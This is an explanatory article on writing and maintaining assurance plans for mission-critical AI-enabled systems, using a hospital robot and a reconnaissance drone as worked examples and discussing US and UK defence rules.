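# AI assurance plans for mission-critical systems: what they contain and how they are kept current

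## What an assurance plan is and where the idea comes from

An AI assurance plan is a working document for an organisation that intends to rely on artificial intelligence for something important. It sets out the activities that will give people good reason to trust an AI-enabled system, who will carry them out and when, both before the system enters service and throughout its use. An AI-enabled system includes all the people and equipment involved, and at least one of its functions depends on AI. For example, a drone, its operator, its radio link and its onboard image classifier form one such system, of which the classifier is only one part.

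Assurance means grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk. This definition follows *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which emphasizes "unacceptable" because no system is free of risk. Assurance plans matter most for mission-critical systems, whose failure would defeat the purpose they serve, even if no one is hurt.

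### A plan, a case and a test report

People easily confuse the plan with two documents that accompany it. A pilot project at MITRE, a US non-profit that runs six federally funded research centres, shows the difference. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype hospital robot that takes an order from a clinician, drives to the patient's room, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record. The team singled out two hazards (real or potential conditions that could lead to harm). The robot could mistake one patient for another, and it could get lost.

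An assurance plan for a hospital robot might address the risk that the robot gets lost. In this example, with invented figures, the plan requires testers from outside the development team to send the robot on 400 trips through two wards before it enters service. They must repeat the trial whenever the hospital changes the floor layout or the developers change the navigation software. The plan also names the person responsible and sets a date and a budget.

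The *test report* contains observations. The robot lost its position nine times in 400 trips. A separate positioning system caught eight of these errors within a minute, and the ninth left a patient waiting for 25 minutes.

The *assurance case* contains an argument, backed by evidence, that an assurance claim is true. A claim is a statement that stakeholders must have sufficient confidence in before anyone uses the system. Here, it might be that no more than one trip in 50 will run over 15 minutes late because the robot got lost. In the case, the team explains why one long delay in 400 trips supports that claim, even allowing for chance, and why the trial routes resemble those of an ordinary working day. The team also records the operating limits, which are the conditions, inputs and uses for which it has assured the system. These limits cover the two wards but not the car park.

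Having only one of these documents in good order is not enough. A clean test report is of little use if nobody has argued that the trial resembled the night shift, and a persuasive case goes out of date if no plan requires anyone to repeat the trial after building work. Robbins and colleagues therefore call the plan prescriptive as well as descriptive, and expect its owners to update it throughout the system's life.

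### Failures that injure no one

"Safety-critical" has a settled meaning in military engineering. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a function as safety-critical if its failure would lead directly to a mishap in one of the two worst severity categories. These categories range from outcomes such as permanent partial disability or a loss of $1 million up to death. The standard has no matching term for a function the mission depends on.

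The gap comes from MIL-STD-882E's definition of a mishap as an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury or illness, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. A reconnaissance drone could fly its route and land intact but miss a convoy because its classifier misclassified covered trucks as farm sheds. The commander would then believe the road was empty, but there would be no mishap under this definition because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged.

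Kapusta and colleagues close the gap by editing the military definitions of hazard and mishap. They replace the list of harms with the single word "harm", which they define to include undesirable effects on society and on mission outcomes. Risk still means the severity of a possible mishap combined with its probability. Under the edited definitions, the missed convoy is a mishap, and engineers can rate and reduce its risk by the same procedure they would use for a fire on board.

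There are also practical reasons for the edit. Mild failures can make a mission fail if they happen often. When the hospital robot got lost, it typically only delayed care or wasted time, but the MITRE team expected this to happen frequently and ranked the risk as critically important. They also treated acceptance by patients and clinicians as something to assure, reasoning that a robot that wastes people's time gives them a bad experience. A conventional safety analysis would probably have overlooked both concerns.

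Safety and usefulness can also conflict. A robot that stops at every doorway it is unsure about injures no one, but it also doesn't measure anyone's pulse, and a team that counts only injuries has no reason to object. Older practice treated effectiveness as a constraint, like time and cost, within which engineers were to reach acceptable risk. Robbins and colleagues make effectiveness part of what must be assured. Many functions are critical to both safety and the mission. If the robot confuses two patients, its readings are useless and someone may receive the wrong treatment.

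### From missile safety to AI

This kind of plan is decades old. Engineers once analysed safety only after the fact, according to *System Safety*, a short history by McAllister and Turner, engineers from the Air Force and Raytheon. It dates the change to a 1962 document on ballistic missiles. Requirements for aircraft, space and electronic systems followed in 1966, and the first edition of MIL-STD-882 in July 1969. That edition, catalogued as NPFC's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1969), already included guidelines for writing a System Safety Program Plan.

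The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (Revision A, 1977) defined a safety plan as a formal description of the planned safety tasks, including responsibilities, methods, milestones, depth of effort and links to the rest of the engineering work. A new or updated plan was required as the system moved from validation through development to production. Once the government approved a contractor's plan, it was attached to the contract. These requirements already covered most of the management side of a modern AI assurance plan.

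Later revisions varied in how much they prescribed. Revision D, in 2000, set out what contractors had to achieve and left out the detailed tasks. "We overdid it," McAllister and Turner wrote while its successor was in draft. Revision E restored the tasks in 2012, including the program plan, but that plan is required only if the contract names it. Otherwise, the minimum is a documented approach to managing hazards. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a Pentagon working group has since listed 62 gaps in the standard, and that a revision F will follow if the department approves one. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still used Revision E as the reference in an instruction it issued in May 2026.

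Civilian industry separately developed a similar document, the functional safety plan. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), usually cited as IEC 61508, covers control equipment that has to work correctly to keep people safe, such as an emergency shutdown system. It organizes the work as a lifecycle from first concept to disposal, and places the planning of validation, operation and maintenance before construction. The functional safety plan results from Clause 6.2.1, which the engineering company ABB quotes in a paper on staff competence. Among other duties, the clause requires whoever has overall responsibility for a phase of the lifecycle to specify that phase's management and technical activities.

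Robbins and colleagues name that plan as a model for theirs. They describe an assurance plan as a guide to the management and technical activities needed to achieve and maintain assurance, which is close to the older wording. Looking beyond injuries also had a precedent. The IEC was mainly concerned with people and the environment, but it allowed engineers to apply the standard to protecting equipment or products where failure could have serious economic consequences.

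In June 2024, MITRE added a process fitted to AI, in which a team discovers what needs assuring, characterises the risks, evaluates them and manages them, filling in the plan as it goes. The robot was one of several pilots. Its team wrote the sections on upkeep after deployment, including a procedure for managing changes, but did not put them into practice, so the pilot provides evidence only for how a plan works before deployment.

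Ariel Kapusta, one of the MITRE authors, then led the 2025 framework with colleagues from the Pentagon's digital and AI office and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. It fits the process to military approvals and gives the assurance case a formal role. The 2024 paper uses "assurance case" loosely for any piece of assurance work, whereas the framework uses it to mean a structured argument. A system does not count as assured until the relevant stakeholders have accepted the case for its top-level claim. The framework still describes the steps at a high level and leaves templates and worked examples for later.

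### Two meanings of one word

The two papers also define assurance differently, and the difference can cost money. Robbins and colleagues define it as "a process for discovering, assessing, and managing risk" throughout the system's life cycle so that the system works effectively for its stakeholders. Kapusta and colleagues define it as the grounds for confidence that such a process yields, and give the process a separate name.

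The first definition emphasizes ongoing work. That suits AI, because engineers understand its risks less well than those of, say, machine tools, and much of the work is finding out what could go wrong. The definition's weakness is that a team can complete every activity and still not know whether the system is fit for use. MITRE acknowledges this, noting that some stakeholders may find the residual risk (the risk that remains after all planned measures) unacceptable.

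The second definition stresses a result that somebody has to judge. If a contract obliges a supplier to "provide AI assurance", the supplier has delivered under the process definition once the workshops and tests are over, but under the second definition only when the evidence is good enough to convince the people accountable for the system. Kapusta and colleagues make assurance depend on the system staying within scope, remaining effective and keeping its risks acceptable, so that readers don't treat grounds for confidence as a permanent certificate.

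The second sense is more useful to someone writing a plan, because they can test each line by asking what confidence would be missing if nobody did what it describes. Even MITRE uses this sense when it describes repeating the process until the system reaches the desired "level of assurance".

### What learned components strain

A learned component gets its behaviour from data, but much of the older assurance practice was designed for software whose rules a programmer wrote.

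Conventional software assurance assumes that someone can inspect the logic. For the most hazardous software, the Department of Defense requires analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code. An engineer who reads the code of a door interlock can find the line that stops the motor while the door is open, and can draw conclusions about every case, including untested ones. The code of a neural network mostly multiplies and adds. Its behaviour depends on numbers set by training, often many millions of them, and an engineer cannot draw such conclusions by reading them.

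Neither AI nor a large conventional program can be tested on every possible input, although Kapusta and colleagues treat this as a difference between AI and deterministic software. The Pentagon's own standard states that the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine and cannot be based on historical data. The real difference is that engineers cannot reason from an AI system's code to how it will behave in untested cases. Assurance therefore depends more on testing, and in particular on the independent test dataset, which is withheld from the developer and used to judge performance in operational conditions.

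In older practice, engineers also expect to trace a failure to a fault, correct it and show that the failure no longer occurs. But a classifier can mistake a truck for a shed even when all its code works as written. Sometimes the mistake has a clear cause, such as a dirty lens or a batch of mislabelled training images. Often the only explanation is that the training data included too few similar cases, or that the truck resembled a shed in some way nobody can identify. Small changes in the input can produce very different outputs, and the model's opacity makes diagnosis harder. The common remedy is to retrain on more examples, but this changes parameters throughout the model and may fix one mistake while causing another.

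Another assumption is that behaviour stays fixed between releases, so earlier test results remain valid. Some AI systems keep learning in service, and many others are retrained periodically. Even a model that is never updated receives new inputs when snow falls or a sensor wears out. Drift is a change over time in inputs, surroundings or model behaviour that can make earlier evidence invalid. To deal with it, plans include reassessment triggers, which are written conditions that, once met, require people to repeat part of the assurance work. The altered floor layout in the hospital was one such trigger.

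On this point, older practice is not as far behind as its critics suggest. MIL-STD-882E already has program offices monitor a fielded system for changes in its users, software and missions, and has an authorised official accept any risk that proves higher than first thought. But while an organisation usually knows about a software change because someone made it, drift can happen without anyone deciding to change anything, and then only measurement will reveal it.

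### What carries over unchanged

MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024) summarises a meeting of US federal officials at which speakers held that AI assurance "need not start from scratch". Much of system safety still applies because it does not depend on how a component acquired its behaviour. Engineers still look for hazards in the whole system, including its users and surroundings, and log each one. They still try to design a hazard out before relying on warnings and training. They check that each measure works, and someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk does so before anyone is exposed to it.

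The hospital robot shows how much such methods can do. The team chose a software architecture in which the robot could confuse patients only if several unlikely, independent failures coincided. To address the risk of it getting lost, they added a separate positioning system, in effect an indoor GPS. On a second pass, they identified 58 risks in the completed system and judged them adequately controlled after tests offline, in simulation, on the robot and with human participants. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers the same approach of placing conventional safeguards around AI-controlled equipment.

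The approach works where something simpler than the AI can detect the failure. A positioning system can detect that a robot is in the wrong corridor, but no comparably simple device can detect that a classifier has overlooked a convoy. Safety standards for functions like the classifier's are unfinished. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, published for comment as BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, sorts AI software into three technology classes. It covers the first class on its own, covers the second only in combination with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and does not cover the third. One part of that specification, listed as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft in April 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition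 of IEC 61508.

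## What the plan contains

Standards for AI functions are unfinished, so anyone writing an assurance plan has to assemble its contents from published schemes and older safety plans. A convenient starting point is Robbins and colleagues' list of thirteen components. Four cover managing the assurance work (PM1 to PM4), three describe the system and its risks (SC1 to SC3), and six set out what people must do to keep the system assured throughout its life (LA1 to LA6).

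The reconnaissance drone can illustrate each component, with invented details. Its classifier flags trucks that may belong to a military convoy, and an operator checks each flag and reports to a commander by radio.

### Managing the work

| Component | A good entry | An empty entry | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM1: activities | Nineteen tasks chosen for this drone, including a winter flight trial, with reasons for leaving out any usual task | A copy of MITRE's process diagram | Whether the team has finished and may ask for approval |
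| PM2: resources and timelines | Winter trial: six weeks from 10 January, 40 flying hours, two analysts, then ten days for review | "Adequate funding for tests" | Whether to delay delivery or drop a trial when money runs short |
| PM3: responsible parties | The test squadron's chief analyst runs the trial and the programme manager approves its outcome | "The project team" | Whose approval counts, and who can send work back |
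| PM4: governance policies | Policy requires a human to confirm every convoy report, so the trial must include operators | A link to the organisation's AI principles | Which uses to rule out before testing starts |

MITRE wants PM2 to cover each activity and its review and approval. Schedules easily leave out the review and approval. If the winter trial ends on a Friday and the drone deploys on Monday, the approver has little time to review the results before signing.

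PM4 is probably the easiest component to fill with useless content. MITRE asks what the organisation's policies imply for the assurance work, so a link to the policies isn't enough. For the drone, the policy on human confirmation means testers must measure how well operators judge the flags, which adds people, time and cost to PM1 and PM2.

### Describing the system and its risks

| Component | A good entry | An empty entry | What depends on it |
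|---|---|---|---|
| SC1: mission and system | Finds convoys of five or more trucks on paved roads, by day, from up to 1,500 metres; not for selecting targets | "An AI-powered surveillance capability" | Which conditions the tests must cover |
| SC2: requirements | The classifier flags 95 of 100 convoys, operators pass on 90 of 100 correct flags, and the radio delivers 95 of 100 reports within five minutes; each has a reason and a test | "High accuracy" | Whether a test result is a pass |
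| SC3: risk assessment | Convoy missed in snow: severity, estimated likelihood, the test that will check the estimate, and the risk left after any fix | A list of hazards, all rated "medium" | Which risks to reduce first, and whether anyone can accept the rest |

Robbins and colleagues say that the harms and likelihoods in a risk assessment should be testable, just as requirements should be. "Bad weather may degrade performance" is not testable because no result could contradict it. Testers could check an estimate that the classifier misses one convoy in five when snow covers the road, and could find it wrong.

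SC2 also needs a rationale for each requirement. Someone will eventually ask to lower the 95 to 90 because the new model runs faster, and whoever decides will need to know whether the 95 was based on the commander's needs or on the old model's performance.

SC3 deserves particular attention when a system uses a general-purpose model. MITRE points out that such a model's general risks may be well known while its risks to a particular mission are not.

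### Keeping the system assured

| Component | A good entry | An empty entry | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA1: records and communication | The test lead files each result within two days and tells the flying squadron about any new limit | "Documentation available on request" | Whether operators know the current limits |
| LA2: configuration | The approved combination of model file, camera software and alert threshold, which ground crew check before each flight | "Latest version" | Which aircraft may fly |
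| LA3: changes | Retraining, a new camera or a move to another region each requires named tests | "Changes subject to review" | Whether earlier evidence still counts |
| LA4: issues | Operators report a missed convoy on a set form; an analyst reviews it within two days and has 30 days to confirm a fix | A shared mailbox | Whether to restrict use during an investigation |
| LA5: monitoring | Each week an analyst checks 200 unflagged images and reports any missed trucks to the programme manager | "Continuous performance monitoring" | When to suspend or reassess the system |
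| LA6: verification and validation | Independent testers fly 120 routes in stated conditions, with pass marks fixed beforehand | "Rigorous testing" | Whether the evidence supports first use |

Of these six, LA3 is the one that teams are most likely to leave half-written. A conventional change procedure begins when somebody proposes to alter the system, so it misses changes in the operating environment, such as snow. MITRE also wants the protocol to specify which environmental changes may require the team to repeat the assurance process. Under LA5, monitoring should cover the whole system as well as the AI, because a weak radio link can lose a convoy report just as a poor classifier can.

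### The order in which a team fills it in

MITRE's process completes the plan's components in four steps. In the first, the team identifies what needs assuring by studying the mission, the proposed system, foreseeable misuse and the known problems of similar systems. It completes all four management components along with SC1 and SC2. In the second step, the team estimates each risk's severity and likelihood and ranks the risks by priority, which begins SC3. In the third, testers check those estimates and complete SC3. In the last step, the team manages the risks by redesigning parts of the system, restricting its use or training its users. It also writes LA1 to LA6, then revises SC3 to show the residual risk.

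The team repeats this cycle before deployment, and early rounds can be simple. MITRE suggests letting stakeholders try a paper prototype while the team is still looking for risks and doesn't yet need precise measurements.

LA6 contains the tests, yet MITRE assigns it to the fourth step, after the testers have evaluated the risks. A team that followed this order literally would write its test protocol after seeing the results, and could choose pass marks that the system had already met. The sensible reading is that the team drafts LA6 before the third step and revises it afterwards.

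### What explicit claims add

Kapusta and colleagues divide the work into prepare, establish and maintain phases. In the prepare phase, developers start the plan, describe the need and the system, and record AI-specific details such as model choice and data use. They then define the assurance claims, decide what evidence each claim needs and who will review it, and set out activities, roles, schedules and resources. In the establish phase, they assess the system, improve it, check the improvements and submit the assurance case, repeating the cycle until the stakeholders accept the top-level claim. The maintain phase lasts as long as the system operates, and events during it can send the team back to either earlier phase.

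Developers write the protocols for the maintain phase during the prepare phase, much earlier than in MITRE's process. If analysts will need to check unflagged images every week, the drone has to store them, and it is cheaper to learn this before anyone has built the recorder. However, the first draft will miss risks that only testing reveals, so the team has to revise it later.

The plan needs eleven of these protocols. Those for monitoring, communication, incidents, modifications and configurations match MITRE's components. Others cover how to deal with emerging risks and how to collect and review information from outside the system, such as operators' complaints and new regulations. Another requires reassessment at regular intervals, even if nothing seems to have changed. The last two cover how to maintain the system's plans and the protocols themselves, whereas MITRE only expects people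 to update the plan as necessary.

The larger difference is the claims. Robbins and colleagues ask for requirements and risks, but nothing in their list obliges the team to state what all the tests are supposed to prove together. The drone shows why this matters. Suppose that it meets all three requirements in SC2 exactly, and that the three kinds of failure are independent. The share of convoys that the commander hears about in time is then

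0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

Every test passes, but the commander still misses nearly one convoy in five. If the team had started with the claim that reports of at least 90 of every 100 convoys on the searched roads reach the commander within five minutes, it would have had to work out what each part must contribute and would have found the shortfall on paper. A careful team could also find it using MITRE's components, by writing a requirement for the whole system, but starting with the claim makes that step harder to forget.

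MITRE's list is stronger in other respects. It makes risk assessment a separate component of the plan, while Kapusta and colleagues require one but leave its method and the participants' roles to the organisation. LA4 calls for deadlines for reviewing, resolving and validating each issue, while the 2025 framework has developers deal with incidents "promptly and effectively". A writer can use the thirteen components as the table of contents, insert the claims between SC1 and SC2, and trace every requirement back to a claim.

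### What older safety plans still add

Task 102 of MIL-STD-882E sets out eleven sections for the system safety program plan. Britain's equivalent is the safety management plan in Def Stan 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). The standard's guidance lists fifteen topics for the plan. Contractors must cover them all unless the ministry agrees to an exception, but can arrange them as they like.

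| Content | Robbins and colleagues | Kapusta and colleagues | MIL-STD-882E, Task 102 | Ministry of Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | No | Yes | No | Separate safety case |
| Mission failure that endangers no one | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Risk assessment | Results in the plan | Method left open | Methods in the plan, results in a hazard log | Methods in the plan, results in a hazard log |
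| Qualifications of key staff | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Audit of the planned work | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change management | Yes | Yes | No section of its own | Yes |
| Monitoring in service | Yes | Yes | Incident reporting only | Incident data, and more if the contract covers support |
| Longest time between updates | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed | Three years |

The older plans have obvious gaps. The British standard covers operational effectiveness only where it affects risk to life, so it would cover a missed convoy if troops were about to use the road, but not if the commander only wanted a count. The American plan is a contractor's document that sets out staffing for the duration of the contract, but an AI-enabled system may change its behaviour long after the contract ends.

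However, both have stricter management requirements than their successors. Task 102 requires the contractor to summarise the qualifications of key safety staff and explain how it will notify the government before replacing them. The contractor must also include a matrix that links every contractual requirement on hazards to the place in the plan that deals with it, which lets a reviewer find omissions quickly.

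Both standards also provide for audits to check that people are doing the planned work. MITRE mentions audits only as one possible way to monitor the system. The Ministry of Defence goes further and requires contractors to report progress against the plan and explain how they will handle any departure from it. It expects an update at least once a year in most cases, and whenever there is a major event such as a design review. A new supplier, a new technology or a different approach to reducing a risk should also prompt a review.

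An AI assurance plan can adopt all of this unchanged, because none of it depends on whether the system contains AI. The case for adopting it may even be stronger for AI, since many of the planned tasks are repetitive checks made while the system is in service, which people can stop doing without anyone noticing.

### References instead of copies

A plan containing all of this could run to hundreds of pages, many of them repeating other documents. Kapusta and colleagues accept references to existing documents for much of the preparation, and they encourage developers to reuse evidence from safety, cybersecurity and test programmes. In Britain, the safety plan for a complex project can refer to other documents for much of its detail, while a small project may need only a part of the project management plan instead of a separate safety plan.

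For the drone, SC1 can refer to the existing concept of operations and PM2 to the programme's master schedule. If the hazard log already covers crashes and battery fires, SC3 only needs to add the ways the drone can fail its mission. LA2 can rely on the configuration management plan if that plan treats the trained model as a controlled item. LA4 can cite the security team's procedure for intrusions, and much of LA6 may already be in the test plan. Older documents seldom cover retraining or drift, so the plan's writer usually has to draft the rest from scratch, especially the selection of activities in PM1, the claims, and the AI-specific parts of LA3 and LA5.

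Copying content from other documents into the plan causes trouble when one copy changes. Suppose the assurance plan repeats the height limit of 1,500 metres from the flight manual. A year later the flight office raises the limit in the manual to 2,000 metres, and nobody edits the plan. Crews now fly at 1,900 metres, as the manual allows, although the testers never flew above 1,500. The analyst who checks the images each week works from the plan and doesn't know that the limit has changed.

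A bare reference would not have prevented this, because the plan would have pointed to the new limit while the evidence still covered only up to the old one. A useful reference therefore includes the section and date of the document, much as MIL-STD-882E requires titles, dates and paragraph numbers for the standards a contractor uses. The manual's owner must also agree to tell the plan's owner before changing that section.

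Kapusta and colleagues describe developers who have to repeat tests or write several slightly different reports because each office runs its own review. They also describe a danger in relying on separate documents. Security testers may look only for familiar software weaknesses, and a safety board may confirm only that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Both can approve the robot without anyone checking whether a manipulated image could make it move dangerously. An assurance plan that consists of references to those two reviews has the same gap. Somebody has to read the documents side by side and assign the missing work to a named person.

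### The hospital robot

MITRE's best-documented trial of its method used a hospital robot meant to take over routine measurements so that clinicians could spend more time on complex work such as diagnosis and surgery. The team bought a general-purpose robot and installed its own software for moving around and for measuring vital signs without touching the patient (MITRE, 2024).

The team filled in the management components first, then described the system while building it. In its first analysis, the team dismissed many risks as unimportant, which left two hazards, confusing patients and getting lost. Evaluation confirmed that both mattered, and the team changed the design.

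To prevent mix-ups, the robot checks identity in several ways that hospitals already use, such as the patient's wristband, name and date of birth. The design relies on these checks failing independently, and a reviewer should question that. A drowsy patient who agrees to whatever the robot asks could defeat the name and date-of-birth checks together, leaving only the wristband.

MITRE describes the other change in two slightly different ways. In the paper, a separate positioning system checks where the robot is and limits the harm when it gets lost. In the laboratory's overview, additional software helps the robot navigate correctly, which would make it get lost less often. The change may well have both effects, but the distinction matters in a plan because testers would check the first by timing recoveries and the second by counting wrong turns.

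The new parts could fail in new ways, and the team had planned for these failures so that they would do no harm. After testing the completed system, the team judged that the 58 risks from its second pass were adequately controlled, though it found components it could improve further. Neither account includes the number of trials or a failure rate, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

The life cycle part of the plan was not put into practice. Under its procedure for changes, people would review each proposed change to the robot, run automatic tests and possibly carry out further evaluation before making it. The pilot therefore did not show whether hospital staff would have followed this procedure, how much work it would have taken, or whether it would have caught a harmful change.

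### What the pilots can show

MITRE ran four other pilots, on a policy search tool, a system that recommends courses of action, a biometric system and a microscope that uses AI to help diagnose cancer. MITRE describes all five pilots as lightweight, rapid investigations.

The clearest finding came from the pilot of a company's microscope, which displays the AI's results over the pathologist's view. MITRE's team wrote software to degrade the images as everyday use might, by changing the focus and lighting, adding the coloured fringes that lenses can cause, and darkening the edges. These changes caused problems in identifying potentially cancerous cells, and the team suggested that the company refine the product before using it in a clinic. The team also reviewed identity checks for places such as airports and found that document checks were vulnerable to falsified data. It listed potential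 risks as well, including that face verification might work less well for some demographic groups.

These results suggest that people who follow the first three steps can find important problems early enough to act on them. In the robot's case, the design changed as a result. MITRE also found that a team can stop after any step and still benefit, since stakeholders could use even the first report on a system's assurance needs.

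It is unclear whether the method works better than the alternatives, because no second team examined the same robot or microscope with ordinary safety analysis. A competent engineer might have thought to blur the images without a thirteen-part plan. MITRE designed the method, ran the pilots and judged the results. It reports that some concerns in one pilot arose because the designers had not captured enough expert knowledge of the task, a problem that may have no standard metric.

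The published pilots provide almost no evidence about what happens after deployment, which is the part that distinguishes an assurance plan from a good investigation. Later work has not provided this evidence either. The US National Institutes of Health ran further pilots with MITRE, but these dealt with the obstacles researchers face, and NIH (2026) reported a lack of standard guidance and a reliance on custom-built tools. To find out whether the life cycle components work, someone would have to follow several systems in service for a year or more and record which planned checks people carried out, what those checks caught and what they missed.

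### A short test for a reviewer

The Ministry of Defence requires a safety plan detailed enough to determine what people will do, who will do it, when, and with what methods and tools. A reviewer can apply that standard to any line of an assurance plan by asking whether a newcomer could carry it out next Monday. Several signs suggest that the document only describes the system and the good intentions of its owners:

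- Nobody appears in the sentences about work. "The model is monitored for drift" could be true of a system that no one has looked at since spring.
- No test result or monitoring figure would stop the system from entering service or take it out again.
- The tasks before deployment have dates and budgets, and the tasks after it have neither.
- The text would suit a different system if someone changed the name on the cover.
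- References lead to whole documents, with no section or date.
- The system has changed since approval and the plan has not.

A plan that avoids all of these problems may still not match what people are actually doing. One useful check is to call someone named in the plan and ask what they have to do next, and by when. Some people will not know that they are in it.

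## Who owns the plan, what the rules require and what suppliers must provide

One person has to answer for the plan as a whole, even if it names someone for every task. This owner keeps the plan up to date, finds money for the work and notices when a task has lapsed. Six parties usually share the work, and their duties change when the system enters service. For the drone, they might divide the work as follows.

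| Party | Before service | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Programme office | Owns the plan, budget and supplier contract | Hands over the plan and manages upgrades |
| Developer | Builds the classifier and supplies evidence about it | Announces changes and corrects faults |
| Operator (the flying squadron) | Explains what the mission needs and takes part in trials | Flies within the operating limits and reports missed convoys |
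| Independent tester | Holds the independent test dataset and runs the trials | Repeats tests after a reassessment trigger |
| Authorizing body | Decides whether the drone may enter service | Restricts or withdraws that permission |
| Monitor | Specifies what data the drone must record | Checks images each week and reports problems |

The programme office is the natural first owner of the plan because it controls the money and the contract. The developer knows the classifier best, but as owner it would decide how hard to look for faults in its own product. Independent testers would have a similar conflict if they owned the plan, because any pressure to meet the delivery date would give them a reason to shorten the trials.

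### Handing the plan over

After delivery, a programme office often shrinks or turns to the next version, so ownership of the plan should move to whoever operates or maintains the drone. The new owner needs a budget, access to the test dataset, the authority to ground the aircraft and a way to instruct the supplier. Teams can easily overlook the last. If the contract stays with the programme office, a squadron that wants the supplier's logs has to ask people who now have other work.

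A sensible handover has a set date and a period of overlap. For the first three months in service, the new owner could run the weekly checks while the programme office remains responsible for them. The new owner will then find any missing password, dataset or contract right while someone can still supply it.

Owning the plan can take little time. If the analyst spends a minute on each of the 200 unflagged images in the weekly check, the work takes about 170 hours a year. But those hours may not be funded once the development money runs out. If the analyst moves to another job, the drone still flies and the commander still receives reports, but nobody is looking for the convoys that the classifier misses.

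Other losses appear later. The supplier emails notice of a new model version to an office that has closed. The testers who knew why the pass mark was 95 have left, and nobody has added winter images to the test dataset. When a commander asks whether the drone works in snow, the squadron has to pay to repeat much of the original work.

Some evidence supports this worry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and ten selected projects cannot represent them all. Still, a project whose staff are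 unsure about monitoring is unlikely to have a funded owner for that work.

### US defence: section 1533

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence authorization act, the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models and to apply it to every major AI system. The act became law on 18 December 2025 and set these deadlines:

- 1 June 2026: the secretary of defense sets up a cross-functional team under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO).
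- 1 January 2027: the secretary names organisations to lead on AI in particular fields.
- 1 June 2027: the team completes the assessment framework.
- 1 January 2028: the department finishes assessing all major AI systems.
- 31 December 2030: the team disbands, and a successor takes over its duties.

The framework must include performance standards, documentation requirements, test procedures, security requirements, compliance with ethical principles and time periods for validating models. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. Programmes already have DoD Manual 5000.101 to guide testing.

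A system counts as major only if it is part of, or materially affects, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. At least 500 people in the department must also use it each year, and it must support military operations, training or planning, or the department's business functions. Systems used solely for research or testing are excluded.

The threshold of 500 users suits office software better than weapons and sensors. If 60 people fly the drone and read its reports, it is exempt from the mandatory assessment in section 1533 however many missions depend on it, while a personnel system with 5,000 users could require assessment. Exemption is therefore not a sign that a small mission-critical system is low risk.

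The schedule is also tight, with only seven months between the framework deadline and the deadline for assessing every major system. Congress asked for validation periods but did not require each system to have an assurance plan or a funded owner, so a department could meet every deadline and still have systems that nobody monitors after their assessment.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon set up the team by June 2026. The secretary must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each step but does not have to publish anything. The CDAO's office, which leads the team, had already struggled with related work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office had filled only three of ten authorized posts for responsible AI by February 2026. The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet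 from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on the same GAO report. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have eased.

GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles and how often it meets, and fix the staff shortage. The department agreed to both. The CDAO currently writes guidance and the military services and agencies carry it out, so a programme office cannot expect the CDAO to do its assurance work for it.

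Congress was still working on the next authorization act in early December 2026. A House subcommittee's proposals from May, summarized in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, include a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, an incident reporting programme and an update to the policy on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences the use of force. The update would add requirements for testing, human involvement and rapid revalidation. The summary lists no amendment to section 1533. In October, senators from both parties proposed reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

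### UK defence: JSP 936

Britain's main policy is a Joint Service Publication from the Ministry of Defence, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It is a directive to the ministry and the armed forces, and applies five ethical principles throughout an AI system's life: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Risk owners must judge throughout that life whether the evidence is adequate, so they have a reason to keep an assurance plan after the system enters service.

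The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that each of the ministry's component organisations has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Project teams can turn to this officer when two offices disagree about who should act. But one officer for a whole organisation cannot own the plan for each system, so the drone's plan still needs its own owner. The technology industry's trade association, techUK (2026), describes British oversight as fragmented, with responsibility spread across defence and no single approved framework for models.

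*AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a June 2026 paper by Cockburn and Farrow, examines how hard the directive is to apply. They used a structured interpretive review to identify what would make each requirement difficult to meet, and sorted the difficulties into eight areas. These include the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, human-AI interaction and ethical considerations, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

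Such difficulties could arise with the drone. A risk owner might have results from 120 test routes but no agreed rule for deciding whether 120 is enough. Two years and four model versions later, there might be no way to tell which results belong to the version now flying. If operators confirm flags more readily when they are tired, a test of the classifier alone would overstate how well the whole system works. An ethical principle such as "understanding" does not specify how much an operator needs to know about the classifier.

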